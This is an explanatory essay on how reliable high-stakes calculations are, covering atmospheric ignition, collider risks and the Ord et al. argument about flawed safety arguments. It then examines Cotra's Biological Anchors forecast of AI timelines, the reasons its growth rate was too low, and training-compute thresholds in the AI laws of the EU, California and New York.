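No bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV to ignite the atmosphere. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller hot region would lose most of their energy. Heating a sphere of that radius would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expected at most 1% of it to do so, which raises the requirement to at least 150,000 tonnes. Trinity fissioned about one kilogram, roughly a hundred-millionth of that amount.

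The 1946 report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" says that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental data "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion cross-sections. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young experimenters what the measurements were for. The measured chance of fusion was smaller than the report had assumed.

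The Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation in 1975 with even more extreme assumptions. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, more than seven times the largest bomb ever tested, in air whose nitrogen had five times the geometric cross-section at high energies. The burning soon stopped and added less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy. In a simulated sea with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium (heavy hydrogen, which fuses more easily), burning added 0.006% to the energy of a 500-megaton source.

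Bethe (1946) published a different argument against a bomb igniting the air or water a few months before the secret report. The air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even there, hydrogen takes several million years to use up the carbon, which is too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10^14. Stars also contain plenty of the elements in air and water, which would have burned up already if they reacted easily.

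Bethe acknowledged that the temperatures inside stars come partly from theory, and he used the argument from stars only to support the nuclear calculations. He thought the greatest danger in those calculations was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually easily. Even the strongest possible resonance would fall many powers of ten short of causing a chain reaction.

### Compton's "three in a million"

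Popular accounts often give the chance of igniting the atmosphere as three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and "calculation proved the figures slightly less".

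So even in Buck's account, the number was originally a limit on acceptable risk. The radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it as a probability in a 1975 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. That article led to the Livermore recalculation. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

No known calculation produced any of these figures. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss, and contains no probability. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and he thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Compton may have had a limit like this in mind, but there is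 no good reason to treat three in a million as an estimate of the risk.

Bethe's reply to Dudley was that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but a proof of impossibility is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the point as a formula:

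P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A). A safety report can give only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, because no argument can fully cover the possibility that it is unsound. If Bethe's argument shows that ignition is impossible, then P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) still includes the second term, the probability that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens.

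Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is unlikely, so the reader gives that one in 1,000 too. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

The result is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so the total would hardly have changed if the report's figure had been one in a trillion.

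The correction depends strongly on the probability one starts with. The table assumes that an argument has a 1% chance of failing, and that X is then as likely as not. (For most catastrophes 50% would be far too high, but it makes the pattern easy to see.)

| Probability according to the argument | Probability after allowing for failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 50% |
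| 90% | 89.6% |
| 99.9999999% | 99.5% |

Uncertainty about a calculation raises tiny probabilities, lowers near-certain ones and barely changes middling ones. This answers the objection that more uncertainty could just as well make a catastrophe less likely. That would be true if the starting figure were 50%, but almost any value of P(X|not A) is higher than one in a billion. The same reasoning applies to a calculated probability of an AI catastrophe.

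Ord and colleagues use retractions to roughly estimate how often arguments fail. The raw retraction rate in a large database of biomedical papers was 6.3 in 100,000. The rate if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones was estimated with a statistical model at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Ord and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

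A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The 1946 report used the wrong cross-section but correctly concluded that the atmosphere was safe. Anyone who counts such flaws as failures has to assign a correspondingly low value to P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Retractions don't help estimate this probability, which is usually harder to estimate than the probability that the argument is flawed.

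### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity is adequate for many problems although it isn't exactly true.

Suppose the theory and the calculation each have a 99.9% chance of being good enough, and the model has a 99% chance. The whole argument then has a 98.8% chance of being sound. Making the calculation perfect would raise this by only 0.1 percentage points, because most of the risk is in the model.

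People make calculation errors even when the stakes are high. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In studies of hospitals, staff got roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues think that risk analysts are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that a simple calculation contains a mistake.

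Their example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites a newspaper report from that April that put the expected yield at 4 to 6 megatons and the actual yield at about 14.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which neutrons split to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it too, producing more tritium and therefore more fusion. Ord and colleagues say that lithium-7 contributed the bulk of the energy. That is misleading, because most of the yield came from uranium in the bomb, which split when neutrons from the fusion hit it. But they are right that the designers knew the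 general theory and left an important reaction out of the model.

The yield was 2.5 times the central prediction of 6 megatons, a miss of 0.4 orders of magnitude. That was tiny compared with the vacuum energy miss, but fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Five weeks later, another bomb in the same series, Castle Koon, yielded 0.11 megatons instead of the expected 1, a miss of almost an order of magnitude, but in the safer direction.

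The actual yield fell outside the predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons because the designers had calculated the range without the missing reaction. An omitted reaction would also have been the most serious threat to the ignition report's conclusion. Using a cross-section that is too high adds a safety margin for the reactions included in the calculation, but not for one that was left out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did check several other reactions, including those between nitrogen and hydrogen, and acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way.

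### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Ord and colleagues' example of a theory failure isn't a hazard calculation. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the Earth's age from the heat coming out of it. He assumed that the planet had started at the temperature of molten rock and had cooled by conduction ever since. Just below the surface of a cooling body, temperature rises steeply with depth at first and more gently as time passes. The age is therefore

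t = T^2 / (π κ G^2)

where T is the starting temperature, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is the present rise in temperature with depth. Kelvin used 7,000°F (about 3,900°C) for T, 400 square feet per year for κ, and 1°F per 50 feet for G. This gives 98 million years, and he allowed a range of 20 to 400 million.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so Kelvin's central estimate was too low by 1.7 orders of magnitude. Later experiments suggested that rock melts at a much lower temperature than he had assumed. The calculated age depends on the square of that temperature, so halving the temperature divides the age by four, to about 24 million years. In 1897 Kelvin settled on 20 to 40 million years. The more accurate melting temperature had made his estimate worse, as Tuve's cross-section would have done for Frisch and Peierls's estimate.

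Kelvin's first estimate of the Earth's age left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about at the time. Ord and colleagues therefore count the omission as a failure of the background theory. The same omission today would be a failure of the model.

But Kelvin's former assistant John Perry found a different problem in 1895, the year before the discovery of radioactivity. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the deep interior as slowly as through rock at the surface. At that rate, conduction would have cooled only about the outer hundred kilometres in 98 million years. Perry argued that heat might travel much faster further down, for instance because hot material flows. The deep interior would then keep supplying heat to the outer layer, so the steep rise in temperature with depth would last far longer.

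With Kelvin's values for κ and G, an Earth that cooled evenly throughout would lose only about 640°C in a billion years at the present rate of heat loss. Perry showed that such an Earth could be billions of years old. Kelvin at first admitted that his upper limit might have to be ten times higher, but two years later he published the narrower range.

This makes Kelvin a poor example of a pure theory failure. Adding radioactive heat alone would still have left his estimate of the Earth's age far too low, because conduction couldn't have brought up enough heat from deep inside in the time. His bigger mistake was an assumption in his model, which Perry could identify using the physics of the day. Independent critics can question such assumptions, although they can't check whether an argument omits undiscovered physics.

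### Colliders

In 1999 and 2000 physicists assessed whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York could destroy the world. One fear was that empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state, in which case a violent enough collision could create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light. Another involved strange matter, a hypothetical material containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary matter. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a small lump might convert the whole planet into strange matter.

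The usual defence of colliders is that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been hitting the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. But anything dangerous that a cosmic ray made would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Moon, while a head-on collision in a machine could leave it almost at rest.

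Dar, De Rújula and a colleague used collisions between cosmic rays in open space to estimate the risk that RHIC would make dangerous lumps of strange matter. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any lumps made in these collisions, and new stars would absorb them. If the lumps were dangerous, more stars would explode than astronomers observe. The three physicists used the observed number of supernovae to calculate a risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year of running RHIC.

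Ord and colleagues say the argument has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, which they say would easily overshadow the risk estimate. It would if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, is more than about 1 in 1.5 million, since 0.3% of that is 2 × 10^-9, the risk estimate itself.

The cosmic ray argument had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. If such disasters were common, most planets would be gone, but anybody able to ask the question would still be living on one that had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using a model of when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 per year. This upper limit was lower than the previous one,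 but it relied on new assumptions that could be wrong.

For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the main worry was black holes. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined several arguments that they would be harmless:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost at once.
2. If they didn't decay, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays make, and it has survived them.
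3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime, or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. If each had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. If one mistake about gravity could invalidate all three, that chance might be close to 1%. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any of its parts and recommend the same approach for other risks. They also recommend independent checks of the calculations and a separate team whose job is to argue that the danger is real.

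Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC needed more analysis. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

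It isn't clear that 0.15% is a bold figure. When a safety argument fails, people return to what they would have believed without it, and most experiments with a faulty safety argument are presumably safe. But past experience doesn't show how low the number should be, because nobody would survive such a disaster to record it. The LHC has run since 2008 without harm, which is weak evidence for the same reason, and because an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster would usually cause no harm either.

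### Does the method forbid everything?

Even if a small chance of error in a safety argument is enough to stop a collider, Ord and colleagues argue that it doesn't rule out dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But because there is no plausible way for it to do so, they consider not dropping it just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out.

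That works for the pencil, but it doesn't specify how plausible a mechanism has to be before the two sides no longer balance. Strange matter was a serious hypothesis in physics, although nobody had evidence that it was dangerous. Someone still has to judge whether it is plausible enough to upset the balance, because the formula doesn't determine that.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong, and that people should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the choice is between the report's one in a billion and the corrected one in a million:

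0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-7

The result is one in ten million, still about 100 times the report's figure. It would fall to twice the report's figure only if a reader were about 99.9% sure that the correction was a mistake.

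## Brain and evolution estimates of the computing needed for advanced AI

Nobody knows how much computing it takes to make a machine that can do what people do. The only working example is the human brain, so forecasters have estimated how much a brain computes and when computers would match it. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach and expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and both predicted the late 2020s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

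Those forecasts compared the speed of a computer with the speed of a brain. But developers also have to train an AI system, which takes far more computing than running it for a while. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Biological Anchors, instead estimated the computing needed for training. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report was the landmark forecast of its kind in the early 2020s. Its median date of about 2050 now looks late to many forecasters, and there is enough data to see which part of the estimate contributed most to the error.

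### How much a brain computes

The estimate is of how many floating-point operations a computer would need to do the brain's work, since the brain doesn't perform such operations itself. One way to estimate this is to count signals. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report, which Cotra relied on, estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each of which passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times per second. That makes between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 signals per second. The estimate then depends on how many operations to count for each signal.

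Cotra put the brain at 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, with a median of 10^15 and a long tail of higher values. The brain estimate alone therefore spans three orders of magnitude. Dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, may also perform computation, which Carlsmith had reasons for mostly leaving out. The blogger Scott Alexander, in the 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, thought the range was broad enough as long as the unknown factors don't all push in the same direction.

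### From a brain to a training run

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need 10^16 operations per second, ten times the median estimate for the brain. Man-made machines tend to use one to three orders of magnitude more energy than their natural counterparts, which is a reason for a higher estimate. But people evolved many skills that an office assistant doesn't need, which is a reason for a lower one. Cotra also compared existing AI with animals. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra found it reasonable to call it about as sophisticated as a bee.

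A model of that speed, if it resembled the neural networks of 2020, would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Cotra then used a fitted rule for how much data a model needs. The number of training examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 10^13 examples. The training compute is

C = F × N × H

where F is the model's operations per second, N is the number of examples, and H is the "horizon", the number of seconds of experience that go into each example. With F = 10^16 and N = 10^13, C is 10^29 × H. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, points out that Cotra's figures centre on 10^30 × H, and suspects that this is because Cotra multiplied whole ranges instead of medians.

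A bigger model performs more operations per second (F) and also needs more training examples. The total computation for training (C) therefore grows as F to the power 1.8, so three orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain become more than five about training. Errors grow even faster in the vacuum energy calculation, which uses a fourth power, and in the critical mass calculation, which uses a cube.

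Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback after about a second, but one learning to do research might not get feedback on an idea for years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) and split this range into short, medium and long.

### Lifetimes, genomes and worms

Cotra added three other biological anchors. The genome anchor uses the same rule for training data but sets the model's parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. Few researchers could have designed such a compact model in 2020, and Cotra was sceptical of this anchor.

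The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, the total is 10^24 operations. Cotra raised this by a factor of 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because AI needs much more experience than a child. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, was trained on roughly 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading.

Even 10^27 operations seemed suspiciously low. AlphaStar had already used about 10^23 at a cost of around $1 million, and several companies could have afforded a much larger run if it would have produced a transformative model. Cotra ruled out anything below 10^23 and discounted values up to 10^27. This correction, based on observation, removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime estimate, all from the low end.

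The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

Cotra's figure is 10^41, though some later accounts give it as 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked it another way, by calculating how much computation the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun could support if all of it were used as efficiently as in a human brain or body. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10^40 for the brain and 2 × 10^40 for the body, both less than one order of magnitude below Cotra's figure.

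The two methods agree surprisingly well, but both count only what happens inside animals. Nuño Sempere objected that anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the environment that determined which animals survived. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computing this would take but made little progress. If it would take a lot, 10^41 may not be a safe upper limit.

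The table shows the medians with 2020 algorithms, and the probability Cotra gave to each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Training compute, in operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | somewhat above the short-horizon figure | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
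| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | unknown | 10% |

These medians cover 14 orders of magnitude, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* puts the span of the combined distribution at over 20. The probabilities are Cotra's judgement. The three hypotheses that need less computing than the medium horizon total 35%, as do the three rows that need more, so the overall median falls near the middle of the medium-horizon hypothesis. Changing the evolution figure from 10^41 to 10^45, or even to 10^161, would hardly move the overall median.

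A bad anchor can shift the median only as far as its share of the probability allows, whereas in a product, one factor that is 120 orders of magnitude too high makes the answer too high by the same amount.

### From an amount of computing to a date

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, explains that the method treats computing as the main obstacle to progress. The estimated date of advanced AI then depends on how quickly developers can increase their computing to the amount needed.

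Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year after 2025.

At that rate, an order of magnitude takes 2.5 years. GPT-3 had used about 10^23 operations, and the medium-horizon figure is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher, so closing the gap from 2020 would take about 29 years, until 2049. The full model, in which spending grew faster before 2025 and all three trends eventually levelled off, gave a similar median of 2052. Cotra rounded this to 2050 and considered 2040 and 2080 the earliest and latest plausible medians.

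### The growth rate was too low

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares expected and actual growth in effective compute, using Epoch data that John Crox had collected to update a later version of the model. Alexander says Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. (This is higher than the 2.5 above, perhaps because it includes the rapid early growth in spending.) It actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Each year, developers used 3.6 times as much physical computing, and better algorithms made it 3 times as efficient. Physical computing alone therefore grew as fast as Cotra had expected computing and algorithms to grow together.

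Cotra's forecasts for spending and prices were close, even though companies have since spent heavily on data centres. The main error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year but was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this gap accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error in growth. Cotra also didn't account for training runs getting longer.

The expected annual growth in effective compute was too low by less than half an order of magnitude, but the error compounds. After five years of growth by a factor of 10.7 per year instead of 3.6, effective compute is about 230 times higher than expected.

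The 30% came mostly from a 2020 paper in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can work directly on a benchmark like this one, but not on a transformative model that nobody has trained.

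The adjustment was reasonable, but it was in the wrong direction. It explains a little under a third of the error in algorithmic progress, and the rest came from the source. Alexander points to later research showing that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple efficiency gains.

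Cotra had warned readers that this part of the report was based on "very little research". Most of the effort went into the biological anchors. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that the elaborate model depended heavily on one or two trends, though he was mainly worried about hardware. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought Cotra should have used ranges for the growth rates instead of single values. With single values, the model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's median forecast.

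### Would better inputs have fixed it?

Alexander concludes that correcting two inputs, or even just algorithmic progress, would have made the forecast look very good six years later. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Changing yearly algorithmic progress from 30% to 200% raises growth from 3.6 to 8.3 times a year, which closes a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in 13 years instead of 22.

Alexander's other evidence is weaker. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI's own contribution to AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch's growth rates and got 2030, but the new rates alone moved the standard version only from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, Crox also cut the required training compute, the quantity the anchors were supposed to supply, by 3.7 orders of magnitude, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations.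 Crox made this cut because AI systems in late 2024 could already do a small part of AI research.

The forecast date also can't be checked against a true date yet. When Alexander calls the corrected forecast accurate, he means that it agrees with what well-informed people now expect. People have measured the growth rate, so we know the forecast got it wrong, but the error in the date is still an estimate.

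The anchors are mostly untested. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 counts as 7 × 10^28 operations in Cotra's terms. That is well past the lifetime anchor, and AI hasn't yet transformed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, which is some evidence against that anchor. It is still less than a hundredth of the short-horizon figure.

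Alexander thinks the short horizon has been refuted too, since AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI. He seems to confuse the length of task a finished model can complete with the training horizon, which is the amount of experience in each training example. If a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word can do work that takes people hours, short training horizons may be more useful than Cotra expected.

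### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected somebody to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Steady improvement in the efficiency of earlier machines would not have predicted that people would learn to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920. He also argued that if current methods weren't going to work until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

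Alexander replies that progress has been smooth since 2020. The main exception came in 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering a question. He considers this change too small to count as a new approach, and thinks Yudkowsky was right that the date would be earlier, because the existing approach worked faster than expected.

One critic of Alexander's essay thinks the 2024 change is exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier models in the series each used about 100 times as much as their predecessor. Yet AI kept improving quickly, so training compute can't fully explain the progress. Others answer that computing at the time of use soon becomes expensive, so it would bring progress forward by a couple of years without lastingly changing the trend, but a forecast based only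 on training compute would miss even that temporary gain.

More generally, the critic objects to averaging Cotra's anchors, because they are rival theories and at most one of them can be right. Averaging improves noisy measurements of the same thing because their errors partly cancel, but it won't help if all the theories came from somebody who didn't understand what produces intelligence. The critic sees the nematodes as a warning, since it is hard to believe that we can learn much about how to build an AI from the number of worms in the sea.

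Alexander defends Cotra's estimate by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the medium horizon alone gives nearly the same date. Both points are true, but they follow from the weights Cotra chose and are no evidence that the medium horizon is right. The critic makes too much of the worms, because the median would still lie within the medium-horizon hypothesis without the lifetime and evolution anchors. The estimate depends mainly on whether a network somewhat larger than a brain, trained on tasks lasting hours or days, is a sensible guess at what advanced AI requires, and nobody has a theory of intelligence good enough to settle that.

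Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits. Setting limits is probably the best use of the evolution anchor. Cotra gave a 90% chance that 10^41 operations or fewer would be enough for transformative AI. Most readers remembered the 2050 date, but such a limit is not a reason to expect transformative AI in that year.

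### How many years an order of magnitude is worth

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, an error of n orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by

n / log10(g) years

At 3.6 times a year, one order of magnitude costs 1.8 years. At 10.7 times a year, it costs about one.

| Error in the requirement, in orders of magnitude | Change in date at 3.6 times a year | Change in date at 10.7 times a year |
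|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 5 (roughly the effect of the uncertainty about the brain) | 9 years | 5 years |
| 12 | 22 years | 12 years |
| 17 (one human lifetime to all of evolution) | 31 years | 17 years |
| 120 | 216 years | 117 years |

Because available computing grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date relatively little. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of a trillion and still give a date within 12 years of the right one. A roughly correct date would therefore be very weak evidence that the anchors were right.

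An error in the growth rate changes the time needed for every remaining order of magnitude. Closing a gap of 12 orders takes about ten years longer at 3.6 times a year than at 10.7 times a year. At the faster rate, the computing requirement would have to be wrong by about ten orders of magnitude to shift the date as much. The growth rate could therefore badly distort the forecast, even though it was a minor input in a report that dealt mainly with brains and evolution.

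The last row of the table is only arithmetic, because growth can't continue at anything like this rate for 117 years. Cotra capped hardware gains by 2100 at a factor of 2 million, algorithmic gains at five orders of magnitude, and spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Starting from AlphaStar, these limits allow a total gain of about 17 or 18 orders. If the true requirement were 120 orders higher than the estimate, nobody would ever meet it. It can't be 120 orders lower, because that would be less than one operation. Developers have already passed 10^23 operations, so an estimate of 3 × 10^34 can hardly be more than about 11 orders too high.

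The corrected growth rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree well: the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures the least computing that any model has needed to reach a level of ability, and includes improvements made after the main training. It finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical computing, these gains would shorten the time needed to grow by an order of magnitude to between five and seven months.

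This measure may not suit Cotra's question, because it tracks how little computing developers need to repeat something AI has already done, and later developers can learn from the first model. But the choice of definition makes a large difference. Over three years, 16-fold instead of 3-fold yearly gains would add 2.2 orders of magnitude, which would bring the 10^26-operation model mentioned above almost exactly to the short-horizon figure.

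### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Progress may have sped up again. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate loss to computing and data, would suggest a slowdown.

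If the old curves still applied, effective compute would have to be growing by roughly seven orders of magnitude a year. It seems more likely that new methods have changed the curves. The data also come from one company and measure predictions of its own code. Still, the estimate of 10.7 times a year describes the period up to 2025, and using it to forecast from 2026 risks repeating Cotra's mistake.

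Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022. By early 2026, Alexander found that most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In November 2026, Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, close to the date he had estimated in about 2000 from brain speeds. In a debate published two days later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts are about different events, which may explain part of the gap between them.

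Some forecasters have stopped estimating the requirement from biology. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project's team guesses AI will begin to improve itself in earnest once it can complete tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. Researchers can measure the length of the tasks AI can complete each time a new model comes out, whereas they could never measure the number of operations in a worm this way. They still have to guess what length of task is enough.

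## Training-compute thresholds in law

Developers need to know before training a model whether a law will apply to it, so legislators set fixed thresholds of training compute. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. A tenfold difference would be a small error in an estimate based on a biological anchor, but in law it determines which developers must comply. Rijo cites an Epoch AI count of 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations by June 2025. Far fewer were above 10^26.

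### What the lines trigger

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3(64) defines the relevant abilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose.

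California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definition.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes two levels of duties. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering such things as its intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could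 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The law encourages but does not require developers below the threshold to report incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, which became law in its amended form in March 2026, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

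### Where the numbers came from

An executive order by President Joe Biden introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into US policy in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more computing than that. No publicly known model had used that much at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already used the same threshold in a bill.

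California legislators first used the threshold in SB 1047, a stricter bill from 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* gives two conditions for covering a new model, which are more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. At the time, these were nearly the same condition. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in a long training run. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour.

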